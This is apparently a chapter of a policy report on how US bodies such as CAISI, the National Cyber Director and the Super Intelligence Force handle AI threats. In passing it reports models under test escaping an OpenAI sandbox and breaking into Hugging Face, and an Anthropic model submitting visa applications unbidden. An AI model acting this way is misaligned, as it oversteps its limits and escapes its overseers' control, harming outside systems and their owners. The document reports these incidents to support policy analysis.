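The Commerce Department lost much of the contest over AI testing to NSA in the spring, but it kept CAISI, the government's main team of civilian testers. CAISI works inside NIST, the Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, and can call on specialists from other agencies. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Anyone who wants to make an existing civilian body responsible for an unowned AI threat is likely to consider CAISI first.

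### From safety institute to standards centre

President Biden set up the centre in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to help the government evaluate frontier models. His executive order also used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute survived, but its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic.

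In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the new mandate gave more weight to national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. CAISI would be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, sign voluntary agreements with developers and help them write voluntary standards, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. A month later the White House's AI Action Plan suggested more tasks, including recruiting AI experts and monitoring progress abroad. The plan's recommendations don't bind agencies, as the Institute for Progress points out.

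The case for placing this national security work in a standards agency is that testing a model is largely a measurement problem. A good test gives similar results when someone else runs it, and its score reflects the ability it was meant to capture. NIST has worked on such problems in other fields for more than a century. It also writes voluntary standards, so a developer can show NIST an unreleased model without showing it to a regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that NIST's work on frontier AI began in Trump's first term, which may help explain why the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute instead of closing it.

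### How CAISI tests models

A developer that signs an agreement lets CAISI's staff examine its models before release, after release or both. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed earlier ones, which CAISI renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions. Companies can withdraw access, but by early May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

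Testing a model from outside has limits. Gary McGraw, who heads a machine learning security nonprofit, told Goldman that his institute had identified 23 security risks inside the models, where only the companies can manage them. He wants regulators to open these systems to scrutiny, but CAISI can't require this.

CAISI can test many foreign models without anyone's agreement. Chinese companies release the weights of some of their best models, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. CAISI can therefore test some Chinese models more freely than American ones. The Institute for Progress lists questions that these tests should help answer, including how far Chinese developers trail American ones and whether their models contain backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) that would make them unsafe in critical infrastructure. If a Chinese company keeps its weights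 private, CAISI can test only what the company offers to customers.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the centre, now CAISSI, signed a research agreement in February 2025 with Scale AI, a contractor that builds tests for AI systems. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. Experts compiled a benchmark named DualChem, made up of 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed the questions. Most earlier tests had used openly harmful requests, but these questions are ambiguous because the same process might produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

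Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, was more surprised by how they handled risk. Models often answered questions they recognised could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk as high and the benefit as low. Scale keeps the questions private because developers' models tend to learn any test that circulates widely.

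A finding like this would help officials judge whether a company's safeguards work, but it is still a capability evaluation. DualChem's stated aim is to study "uplift", the help a model gives a novice beyond what that person already knows, and accuracy on a set of questions measures this only indirectly. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government must analyse the results and make the decisions, and that Scale could build such tests for any subject officials choose. But Scale has a commercial interest in building them, and the first took twenty months from the signing of the agreement.

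### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI has never had enough people to cover every danger itself. In November 2024 its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, formed and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including NSA and the department's AI office; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

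Members contribute specialists and facilities. Together they develop tests for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, and for risks to infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. They also hold joint exercises in which they try to make models misbehave, and carry out joint "national security risk assessments". On paper, those assessments come closer than anything else CAISI does to the missing threat assessment. This arrangement could bring a biologist from the National Institutes of Health together with a weapons expert from an Energy Department laboratory to examine the same model.

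But NIST presented TRAINS as a way of carrying out NSM-25, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. CAISI can still chair the meetings without a presidential directive, but it has none to cite if a member agency withholds its specialists or results. The founding list also included few agencies that track adversaries. It named NSA but not the FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) or the DNI's office. Some may have joined since. If not, the taskforce can pool much more knowledge about models than about the people who might misuse them.

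### Authority and influence

Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress funds the centre each year, but no statute sets out its duties. They come from Lutnick's announcement and the Action Plan, so a later secretary could rewrite most of them. The centre is also supposed to coordinate agencies on AI risks, which is difficult for a small office that can't give them instructions.

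Conservatives have made this case as well. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for Congress to authorise CAISI in statute, increase its funding and give it ways to influence other agencies. The brief lists coordinating classified threat assessments among the tasks that only the federal government can do. It proposes that CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats become "hubs" of foresight on AI. It also warns that a future administration could impose diversity programmes on such offices, as it says Biden's did. Whatever one thinks of that concern, a new administration could more easily change or close a centre that has no statute.

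The events of 2026 are good evidence that CAISI has little influence. When the administration restricted Mythos and Fable in June, CAISI's then director, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on the technical findings, and his staff seem to have tested the model days earlier. Transformer found that this work had little influence compared with the lobbying of Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI also had only a marginal role when officials delayed GPT-5.6 and then cleared it.

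Transformer notes that the companies' safety documents for these models credit the British AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities but list none from CAISI. The companies choose what to include, so CAISI may have found some too, but outsiders have little to judge it by.

### Directors and the halt to publication

In April 2026 CAISI appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, and the White House removed him four days later. Goldman writes that officials told reporters nobody had informed them of the appointment. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. This is a serious problem for recruitment, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, and officials may be quarrelling with any of them at the time.

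Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department and the research nonprofit MITRE, took over and resigned in July after three months. A department official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre, and Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

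The administration's June halt to published evaluations, which Senator Budd asked the White House about, does not cover everything CAISI writes. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift, and has issued CAISI's advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Scale published the DualChem results itself. Outsiders can therefore study CAISI's methods, but its findings about particular models stay private. Keeping those findings private removes a check on the companies and on CAISI, since nobody outside can judge whether its evaluations are any good.

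### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the rest was the second half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the budget may since have shrunk. In November ABC News counted only the appropriation, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

The Institute for Progress estimated what the centre would need by listing its tasks, working out the staff for each and comparing the totals with similar organisations. A limited version, able to run basic tests for cyber and CBRN dangers and examine foreign models, would cost $26 million a year. A fully equipped version would cost $84 million. About $25 million would go on developing tests and standards, and $14 million on running the tests and monitoring the field. Smaller sums would pay for recruiting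 experts and sharing findings, and the remaining $32 million or so for computing power, contractors and support staff.

In threat assessment, the limited centre could do little to tell intelligence agencies what to look for. The equipped one could work with them on what to collect about foreign AI projects, and could analyse reports of AI-enabled attacks on banks and utilities. The estimate comes from a group that wants CAISI to grow, and it takes every task in the Action Plan at face value. Even so, the White House's 2027 budget request, which officials prepared before they had seen Mythos, was $27 million, slightly more than the limited version would cost.

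CAISI could get more money from NIST as well as from Congress. NIST has about $1.1 billion a year for its core laboratory work, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of it. Moving $10 million to CAISI would hurt other programmes but need no new law, so the shortage partly reflects the administration's priorities.

Pay is a harder problem. Federal salaries top out at about $250,000, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. CAISI has still attracted some excellent people. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some experts will accept less money for work they think is important, though perhaps fewer will after seeing what happened to Burns.

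### The two bills

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is a bipartisan bill led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require Commerce to establish the centre within NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation, and to appoint a director within three months. The centre could test models for any risk to national or economic security, a wider remit than NSA's under the June order, and could use classified material where appropriate. The bill mentions CBRN threats but not loss of control or automated AI research, which the director could add but would not have to.

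One clause would address CAISI's exclusion from this year's decisions by giving its director a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convenes. It would also let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, though the council could still ignore them. The clause might have helped in June if the White House had treated the argument over Fable as an interagency process rather than a series of private conversations.

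The commerce secretary would also report to Congress each year on new AI capabilities that could affect national security, including any that systems might plausibly gain in the coming years. This report is the closest the bill comes to requiring a threat assessment, but it would not have to cover who might use those capabilities or how likely an attack is. It would go to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, not to the committees that oversee intelligence.

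The bill leaves testing voluntary and gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power. The centre could publish information from a company only with that company's consent, and no federal, state or local body could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections should make companies more candid, but they could also make it harder for the government to act. If a developer gave CAISI logs showing that a model had escaped from a test, an official who wanted to restrict the model might have to establish the same facts some other way. It is unclear from the text whether the same limit applies to results that CAISI's own testers produce.

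Under the bill, publishing evaluations would be optional, so the bill wouldn't end the halt imposed in June. Commerce could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. A statute would protect CAISI better than an announcement does, but this section would expire five years after enactment.

The bill authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. That is less than both the White House's request and the cost of the limited version. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reported instead that a House rule capping new spending at $20 million blocked the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do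 roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

Obernolte's draft Great American AI Act, written with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is much more ambitious. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. CAISI would license private organisations to audit frontier models, and companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could reject its recommendations. This would give CAISI regulatory work for the first time, but it would oversee the auditors rather than the developers directly.

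| Provision | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Within NIST | In Commerce, outside NIST |
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year | $100 million |
| Duty on developers | None; testing is voluntary | Engage a licensed auditor |
| Power of the centre | Evaluates and advises | Also licenses and oversees auditors |
| Later move | Secretary may study other places within Commerce | The draft itself makes the move |
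| State AI laws | No provision to override them | Overrides many of them |

According to Transformer, the draft's override of state laws went too far for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. H.R. 9363 made more progress, winning committee approval on 25 June, but there has been no sign of a floor vote since. Bills of this kind often become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend passed that way. If H.R. 9363 is left out of this year's defence bill, its supporters will probably have to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

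### Commerce as host

CAISI's position in Commerce has practical advantages. Developers already give it their models, partly because it can't punish them. It can publish its methods for outside experts to criticise, and much of its work doesn't require a security clearance. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes to build on these advantages by having Commerce sponsor a federally funded research centre for AI. The proposal implies that no existing federal body, including CAISI, has the scale and technical depth for the job.

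The usual objection is that Commerce exists to help business. Its stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", and a finding that a leading American model is dangerous could reduce its developer's sales. H.R. 9363 would preserve this tension by directing the centre both to measure risks and to support American leadership in AI. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments, Transformer reports. An agency can test an industry's products without being hostile to the industry. ABC News gives the example of the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. But that agency also sets mandatory standards, and CAISI would need some comparable independence to report bad news about a company the administration wants to help.

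Commerce has also become harder for companies to trust, because the department that asks them to submit their models voluntarily also sent the letter that took Fable offline. A developer might reasonably worry that CAISI's results will reach the export control bureau. The limit on regulatory use in H.R. 9363 would partly address that worry. Still, the government can benefit from having the testers and a legal power to act in one department, provided that the officials who use the power read the test results first.

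CAISI's distance from classified intelligence seems to be the more serious weakness. Commerce has no intelligence agency of its own. H.R. 9363 would require CAISI's director to consult the intelligence agencies, but would not require them to share what they know. Moving CAISI into a secret agency would bring it closer to that information, but it would lose much of its openness and perhaps some of its staff. On present evidence, CAISI is better placed to supply findings for a threat assessment than to write one.

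The centre's independence is in doubt even in its current home. ABC News reported that, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry. In May Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, had warned that the administration might turn evaluations into "another political tool". Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both outcomes are possible, and more prominence and money would have some value given how little notice anyone took of CAISI in June. But the director's seat in H.R. 9363 would give the centre access to the White House openly and by law, which seems safer than an informal arrangement with no published terms.

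## White House coordination: the National Cyber Director and the Super Intelligence Force

Two bodies close to the president now try to coordinate agencies on AI threats. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in a 2021 statute that only Congress can repeal. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary task force under the Director of National Intelligence, on 4 October 2026. Neither body tests models or gathers intelligence, so each depends on getting the agencies with those jobs to work on the same problem. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI's director a seat whenever the White House brings agencies together on AI policy.

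### Why Congress created the National Cyber Director

Presidents first tried to coordinate cyber policy without a statute. George W. Bush appointed a White House cybersecurity coordinator to help manage the government's cyber work, and Barack Obama kept the arrangement. The first Trump administration abolished the position in 2018. According to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026), the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel on the country's cyber strategy, responded in 2020 by arguing that the job needed a basis in law. Congress followed that advice in 2021.

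Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who championed the new office, argued that only someone inside the White House could produce a strategy for the whole country. He said the director would have "the policy and budgetary authority to reach across government". The office has had much less of that authority than Langevin suggested, but it has lasted. When Trump returned to power in 2025, he nominated a new director, Sean Cairncross, and his budget kept the office at 85 full-time staff but cut its funding by $3 million. Trump had previously abolished the informal version of the office, so his decision to keep the statutory one is decent evidence that a statute protects an office.

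### The director's powers and staff

The National Cyber Director Act makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. The director coordinates how agencies carry out the strategy and advises whether their budget proposals are consistent with it. But an agency head can ignore the advice and spend the money on something else. The Solarium Commission has said that this lack of control leaves federal resources "missing, fragmented or duplicative".

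Frazier recounts that when the National Cyber Director's office opened, John Costello and Mark Montgomery wrote that the law gave the director responsibilities but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". The director's influence would therefore depend on closeness to the president and the president's confidence. Montgomery had run the Solarium Commission's staff, so he was warning about an office he wanted to succeed.

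The response to Mythos largely confirmed the warning. Bessent, who reportedly found Cairncross too slow, took charge. Some officials and people in the industry doubted that Cairncross had the expertise to lead. His two predecessors were Chris Inglis, who had served on the Solarium Commission, and Harry Coker, a former executive director of NSA. Cairncross came from political and private-sector jobs, and told the Senate that he had no technical background in cyber and knew the subject from the "user side".

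That picture of Cairncross is incomplete. Inglis and a range of other cybersecurity professionals endorsed him, and in written answers to the Senate he had called for a robust exchange of information between government and companies, which the draft order would have encouraged. Frazier finds the reported reluctance hard to reconcile with those answers. The reluctance may have had more to do with the draft's other provisions, or with who was promoting the draft.

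Horizon gives the office more credit, reporting that it led much of the drafting. The final order also requires officials to consult the director at nearly every step, including on the binding directives that make agencies improve their cyber defences. The accounts differ partly because Frazier's article, which described the order as on the back burner, came out on 2 June, the same day Trump signed it. They are compatible if Cairncross's staff wrote the text while Bessent, Wiles and Sacks argued over how far it should go. Drafting gives an office some influence over the details, but not the power to decide whether the government acts.

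The office is also short-staffed. Horizon says it has a few dozen staff and that some of those working on AI left around the time of the order. The figure of 85 is the number of posts in the budget, some of which may have been vacant. Even a full staff would be busy, because the director must also oversee the administration's entire cyber strategy.

A more basic obstacle is that the law concerns cybersecurity. The director could reasonably treat the Hugging Face break-in as a cyber incident and call the agencies together. But the director would have no legal basis for doing so if a model helped someone design a pathogen, and only a doubtful one if a model deceived its developer without attacking any computer.

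### The comparison with the US Trade Representative

Frazier wants Congress to strengthen the office by copying what it did for the US Trade Representative, the White House official who negotiates trade agreements. The State Department led those negotiations until 1962, when Congress moved the job to a special representative in the Executive Office of the President because it thought foreign policy had too much influence on trade decisions. Congress later added money and legal authority, and the Carter administration widened the representative's duties. By the end of the 1970s the law gave the representative "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating the agencies that carried it out. The representative also became the president's principal adviser on trade and the country's chief negotiator.

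Frazier proposes adding similar language to the National Cyber Director Act. The director would have "primary responsibility" within the Executive Office for developing and coordinating cyber strategy and assessing how agencies carry it out. The director would also have "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks and could make sure that agencies' regulations didn't contradict the strategy or one another. Frazier also argues for hiring more experts and for giving the office more authority to act on the strategy, citing its lack of control over cyber spending.

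The history supports part of this. Congress took a subject away from a powerful department and gave a White House official a claim to it that has lasted for decades. But the change took more than fifteen years, while officials had to respond to Mythos within weeks.

The comparison with trade policy is weaker for the work itself. Trade policy leads to negotiations, which need one person who can speak for the country. Congress also had its own power to delegate, because the Constitution puts it in charge of tariffs and foreign commerce. Cyber defence has no equivalent negotiations. Several agencies share the work, each under its own laws, and private companies own most of the systems that need protecting. Giving the director "lead responsibility" would not transfer any of those agencies' powers.

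A statutory title doesn't guarantee the president's attention. The law makes the U.S. trade representative the chief trade negotiator, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the May 2025 trade talks with China in Geneva. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part.

According to Frazier, neither Cairncross nor Bessent had advance notice when Trump called off the signing of the AI order. Having a large department and being the order's strongest advocate had not secured Bessent a warning, so clearer wording in the National Cyber Director Act would probably not have helped Cairncross that day. Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who also writes for Lawfare, call this way of making decisions "Governance by Phone Call".

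Congress can do more about disputes between departments, and control over money seems more useful for that than a new title. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, another White House office, may be a better model than the Trade Representative because its director reviews agencies' drug-control budgets and certifies whether they are adequate. With a similar power over cyber budgets, the National Cyber Director could at least embarrass an agency that ignored the strategy.

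This would improve the government's handling of AI-enabled cyberattacks but would do little about the threats that no agency owns. To cover those, Congress would have to extend the National Cyber Director's remit to biology and loss of control and fund staff who understand them, which would amount to creating a new office.

### The White House accord of 29 September

After a summer in which models under test repeatedly broke into real systems, the White House turned to the companies. On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

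The accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. According to Mascellino, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

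2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.

4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers keep the books, internal auditors review them, an outside firm audits them and a committee of the board receives the results. But securities law requires most of these checks, a public body inspects the outside auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company for false accounts. No such law backs the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

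The people involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for Amodei's view by stating that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but it gives no date or condition for doing so.

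Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of the practices in place. OpenAI already had its sandbox, which failed to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face. The weakness may also have been in management. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, executives might have ignored warnings from another internal team too. A board committee that hears directly from the auditors would be more useful, if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

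As Mascellino and Deutscher describe the accord, none of its four layers includes reporting to the government. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. To learn whether a model had escaped, a federal official would still have to wait for the company to disclose it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the time of the signing, Trump was considering a 10-person safety committee and planned to name an "AI czar" by the end of the week, Deutscher reported. That Sunday, 4 October, he announced a task force, led by four people, that will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

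The table lists the officials and their tasks, as reported by Fortune, *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The last column describes what each person's regular job could contribute.

| Official | Regular job | Part in the Force | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; also helps to run the working group on the accord | Intelligence on foreign AI |
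| Emil Michael | Under secretary and chief technology officer at the War Department | Vice chair; builds the reporting system for AI companies | Military technology and purchasing |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | One of the four leaders | Power to act against deceptive business practices |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | One of the four leaders | Federal hiring, including the planned reserve of AI experts |
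| JD Vance | Vice President | Member | Access to the president |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Member | Gold Eagle and contacts with banks |
| The defence secretary | Head of the War Department | Member | Authority over NSA |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science advisers | Member | Contacts in the industry |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Runs the accord working group with Clayton | Cyber policy across agencies |

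Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director to coordinate agencies when a cyber problem cuts across them. But in the president's main effort on AI, the reported role of its director, Cairncross, is to help run one working group, on a voluntary agreement with companies.

The Force has 120 days to write a report that, according to Ruberry, must set out the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for. To determine that properly, the Force would have to deal with the threats that no agency owns. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the members adopted the Force's charter at their first official meeting, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would have made it 1 February.

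The members also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts and business leaders. Gold lists its three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (technologies with both civilian and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". The third should include loss of control, which makes this the clearest request on that subject from a body acting for the president since Trump rescinded NSM-25. The list doesn't mention the theft of models or automated AI research, though the council could include automated AI research under model control.

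It is less clear that the council should write the study. Horizon reported in June that Sacks co-chaired the council and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen were members. All three know the industry well, but Sacks helped stop the draft order in May, Huang has signed the accord, and both Huang and Andreessen have large investments in the companies whose risks the council will describe. Sacks also sits on the Force that will receive the study. The council could still produce a good study, particularly if it draws on CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories, but its conclusions on accountability will deserve careful reading.

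### Incident reports without a reporting law

Michael's task may matter more than either report. His system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at AI companies, according to Stan. Federal officials had no channel for such warnings when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Along with the plan, the Force's four leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

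Stan writes that the Force's first case was an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications while being tested. The case illustrates why someone should collect reports of other incidents as well as hacking. If the model filled in the ordinary forms, there may have been no break-in for the FBI to investigate and no software flaw for Gold Eagle to repair. It would still be worth knowing that a model had approached a real government office without its developer intending it.

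It is unclear what would happen to a company that kept quiet. A task force can't fine anyone without legal authority, and the White House said the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have.

Its members do have powers in their regular jobs. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving the public, and has long used that power against companies that break their own privacy promises. A developer that advertised the accord's outside audits and then skipped them might face a similar case. Military officials can stop buying a company's products. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable in June showed that the administration will use a law written for something else when it is worried enough. Companies therefore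 have some reason to take the warning seriously. But they can't tell in advance which incidents they must report, how quickly, or what the penalty would be, and good reporting systems usually settle those points first.

Anthropic has disclosed more of these incidents than most of its competitors, and if the system were under Michael, the company would be sending the details to the department that declared it a supply chain risk. Companies would probably report more candidly to CAISI, with copies of the reports going to the Force.

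### Arguments for and against the Force

The Force's main advantage is rank. Clayton can call the heads of the intelligence agencies, and the Force's members include the vice president and two cabinet secretaries. The National Cyber Director's position is created by law, but the director needs the president's backing in each dispute. CAISI's director has even less authority, and the post is sometimes vacant. If two agencies disagree about who should examine a dangerous model, members of the Force can settle it in a meeting.

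It also started quickly. Eleven days passed between the announcement and the first official meeting. Congress has moved much more slowly on H.R. 9363.

A third advantage is that the Force can compare American and foreign AI. Clayton's regular assignment leaves out American companies, but as chair Clayton can learn about their models through Michael's system and combine that with foreign intelligence. Before October, no official was clearly instructed to do this. The work needs care because the rules that keep intelligence agencies away from Americans were not written for it. Volunteering a report to a White House task force is different from being under surveillance, but companies will want to know which agencies see the report afterwards.

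Critics noted the absence of CISA, which *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described as "nowhere to be seen". Trump's announcement assigned the Force to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA already does much of this. According to Horizon, its National Risk Management Center leads assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and another of its programmes works with the leading AI companies on cyber defence. The Force has now asked a council of outside advisers for a study that overlaps with this work. CISA may have been left out because it is weak, but its exclusion is unlikely to strengthen it.

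CAISI and the Energy Department, which employ many of the government's model testers and nuclear scientists, are also absent from the reported membership. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Kupor came from Andreessen's investment firm, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber. They are capable people, but leaders of a task force need to recognise when a technical finding is serious, even if they don't run the tests themselves. In June, officials gave CAISI's findings little weight. Adding a few people from CAISI to the Force's staff would do much to fix this.

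The Force also has no basis in law, and its leaders have other full-time jobs. Trump could extend it after February, make it permanent or let it lapse. If it lapses, someone will have to take over Michael's reporting system, or companies will have no one to report to. The intelligence director's office has permanent centres with their own staff. The Force could hand its work to one of them, though Congress might need to change the limits on what they may examine.

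For now, the Force seems more useful than the National Cyber Director for AI threats outside cyber, mainly because no one has barred it from working on them. The Cyber Director's office is better suited to work that will take years, such as getting agencies to replace old systems. A disclosure in December required both kinds of work.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before telling the public. They have not named the algorithms or explained their methods, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

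The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

At least two government bodies had already acted. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break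 RSA-2048* (2026).

On this evidence, the first stage went well. Two competitors reported a dangerous finding before publishing it, NSA warned the networks it is responsible for, and an ally checked the result. Encryption is an old subject with an obvious expert agency, so officials knew whom to call without a new body. NSA has the same conflict of interest here as with software flaws, because a secret weakness would help it break foreign codes. Its advice of 2 December suggests that it put defence first, at least for American networks.

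The next stage will be harder to manage because a software company can fix a flaw in its own product with an update, but a weakness in an encryption algorithm affects every product that uses it, and the owners of those products have to find them and replace the encryption. NSA can press the operators of military and classified networks to do this. CISA can direct civilian agencies, the Treasury can press the banks, and NIST maintains the standards, but the government can only persuade hospitals and most other private companies. Congress intended the National Cyber Director to coordinate this kind of work. Agencies will have to pay for it from their own budgets, however, and the director can only make recommendations about those.

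Someone also has to estimate how soon others could find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third will. That company may be foreign or may keep the discovery secret. A good estimate would combine what Anthropic and OpenAI know about their models with intelligence about developers abroad. Clayton is better placed than anyone else in government to ask for both, and the estimate would help determine whether hospitals and banks have months or years to make the change.

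It is unclear which agency the companies told, or how long before the announcement. It is also unclear whether the report went through Michael's system, whether Clayton or Cairncross had any part in deciding what to publish, and what happens to the models. Outsiders can't tell whether the secret benchmark for designating models covers the ability to find weaknesses in mathematics rather than software. Officials have a good reason to withhold some of this, since details about the affected algorithms could help an attacker, but they could name the official in charge of the response without that risk.

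## The National Counterterrorism Center as a model

The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) already writes the kind of joint assessment for terrorism that the encryption weaknesses need. Congress wrote the center into law in 2004, as part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), after information about a threat split between agencies had stayed inside each of them until it was too late. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Meeting the Cyber Threat* has already used NCTC as its model for dealing with cyberattacks.

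### The gap before 11 September 2001

In the summer of 2001, American officials had many warnings about al-Qaeda, but most pointed to targets overseas. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks and reported in July 2004, found that the foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks abroad while the domestic agencies waited for evidence of sleeper cells at home. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it. Officials briefed the domestic agencies on 5 July but told them not to issue advisories based on the briefing.

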